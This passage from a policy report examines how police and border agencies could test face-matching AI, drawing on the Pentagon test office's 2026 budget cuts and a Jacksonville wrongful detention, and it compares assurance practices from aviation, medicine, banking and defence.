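The budget figures come from *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) by the Department of War (the Pentagon's newer name). The press and the lawmakers give 126 as the starting number of posts, while the unit totals in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89. On either count, the office has lost about half its posts or more.

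Its 2027 budget isn't settled. A draft bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would provide $127.4 million, still 62% less than in 2026. Temporary government funding runs out on 11 December 2026, and in late November party leaders hadn't agreed on total defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

Congress has tried to protect the Pentagon's test office. Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Boost Key Pentagon Test Office Slashed by Hegseth* (2026) describes a January 2026 statement, without legal force, in which lawmakers credited the office with preventing the "catastrophic failure" of weapons. The defence policy law for 2026 also requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office's director to do the job. Months later, the Pentagon requested a third of the office's previous budget.

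The number of programmes fell partly for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests and cancelled weapons. The reorganisation also streamlined some processes. But staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know, and that faults were now more likely to reach troops without anyone documenting them. GAO didn't report any case of this happening. Hegseth has defended faster purchasing in general by arguing that taking more risk when buying weapons reduces risk in operations, because troops get the weapons sooner. That may be true of weapons that work, but someone still has to test them to find out which ones do.

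#### Lessons for security agencies

The office's experience shows that legal independence doesn't protect testers from losing most of their staff. A similar office for police or border AI would need a budget that the agencies it tests can't cut, perhaps one provided directly by Parliament or Congress.

It would also need its own copy of the data. A contractor managed the Pentagon office's test data, and when Hegseth's order stopped the contract, staff had trouble getting access for about two months. Testers could have the same problem if a supplier holds all of a police force's match records.

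Agencies can also use special routes to avoid tests. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on one fast-track route, and staff feared that the services would use it to avoid testing requirements. Agencies could use the pilot exemption for federal AI in the same way, so testers should be able to select any pilot for a full test.

The publication of test reports also needs protection. On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). This concern is reasonable for future reports but a weaker argument for withdrawing old ones, which adversaries have had years to copy.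 Warren and her colleagues point out that the law requires a version that anyone can handle without special safeguards.

DHS has its own test office, in its science directorate, but that office concentrates on major purchases, generally those that will cost at least $300 million over their lifetime. A phone app that uses another agency's face-matching service can cost far less and still affect thousands of people. An office for security AI should choose what to test by potential harm as well as by price. Until one exists, an agency that wants to expand a system could first ask another agency's staff to test it and publish the result.

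### One wrongful detention

Jalil Richardson spent 86 days in custody in Jacksonville, Florida, after an "85 percent match" and a photo line-up, though his time cards showed he had been at work. The table shows what each practice might have added in his case.

| Practice | What it would have recorded | Who would have investigated | What could have changed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation certification | Before use, a wrongful arrest as a grave hazard, and the safeguards against it | The certifying body | Every force with the product would need evidence besides likeness |
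| Confidential reporting | Earlier near misses in which detectives had trusted a similar match | An outside body like NASA's | A warning to all forces |
| Independent investigation | The search, the line-up, the unchecked time cards and the pressures on staff | A body with no role in policing | Public recommendations to police, prosecutors and the supplier |
| Medical harm reporting | A serious injury report from the supplier or the sheriff | A regulator | A notice to every customer, or a recall |
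| Bank validation | A wrong match against that software version and threshold | Validators in the sheriff's office | Little, unless they published it |
| Defence testing | Before wider use, how often detectives arrest the wrong person in mock cases | A test office outside the force | Legislators could delay purchases by other forces |

Some of these practices could have spared Richardson, though most of the benefit of the others would have gone to people in later cases. A certification rule requiring evidence unrelated to his face would probably have sent a detective to his employer. A mock case with hidden time cards could have shown beforehand that detectives didn't look for such evidence.

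An independent investigator could have compared his case with similar arrests in Florida and other states and looked for common causes, such as officers reading "85 percent" as the probability that they had the right man. If that was a cause, the supplier could change the display for every customer. A validator like those used in banking might have spotted the same problem but would have had no authority outside Jacksonville.

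None of the practices for responding to an error would have started until somebody recognised the arrest as a failure of the process that led to it. The jail knew when Richardson went free, so a duty to report such releases would start those practices more reliably than waiting for him to find a lawyer.

### Do borrowed procedures become paperwork?

Critics of this approach argue that agencies will adopt the procedures without applying them rigorously. Boeing's hazard assessments and JPMorgan's model reviews support this concern, since neither prevented a disaster. A small police force might also spend money on documents that would be better spent on training detectives.

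Assurance researchers have not yet fully answered the objection. Kim and colleagues tried their own assurance process on a business tool and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They found early signs that the process identifies real problems, but they didn't try to show that a better process causes better results, which would take years of data from many organisations.

These practices can work when a bad result has consequences. A weapon that fails its operational test can lose its funding, and a bank whose losses exceed its forecasts too often has to hold more capital. If an agency must file an assessment but can deploy the system regardless of the result, staff will treat the assessment as a form to complete.

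In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) discuss audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. They too worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". They propose that auditors choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's, and that findings lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They also want rules to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. These proposals would suit police software, where suppliers often choose which results to present.

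An agency can check whether a procedure has become mere paperwork by asking when it last led to a system being delayed, changed or stopped. If nobody can remember a case after several years, the agency should put a deliberately flawed system through the procedure to see whether reviewers catch the flaw. If they miss it, the agency should drop or redesign the procedure. The time saved could go to test walks or reviews of past matches.

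| Verdict | Practice | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Usable now** | Ranking hazards, with independent evidence required for the gravest | A police force or border agency can adopt this as policy |
| | Trials of whether a tool helps | Needs enough cases and a fair comparison |
| | A register of every search and its outcome | Staff must add errors that emerge later |
| | Change plans agreed in advance | The contract must give the agency test access |
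| | Inventories, separate validators and comparison with outcomes | Validators need the influence to stop a system |
| **Needs new law or a new body** | Confidential reports of near misses | Officers must trust whoever receives them |
| | Independent investigation of wrongful detentions | Needs access to records and a duty on police to report cases |
| | Compulsory reports of harm | Must cover both the supplier and the agency |
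| | Approval by an outside regulator | Needs the power to refuse |
| | An independent test office | Needs its own data and a budget the agencies can't cut |
| **Does not fit** | A calculated failure rate of one in a billion | Face-matching errors aren't random faults in parts with known failure rates |
| | Approval because a product resembles an older one | Similar products can have very different error rates |
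| | Waiting for a visible accident | Most wrongful stops and misses never become public |
| | Protection from discipline for officers who report their own wrongful arrests | It would weaken accountability to the person arrested |
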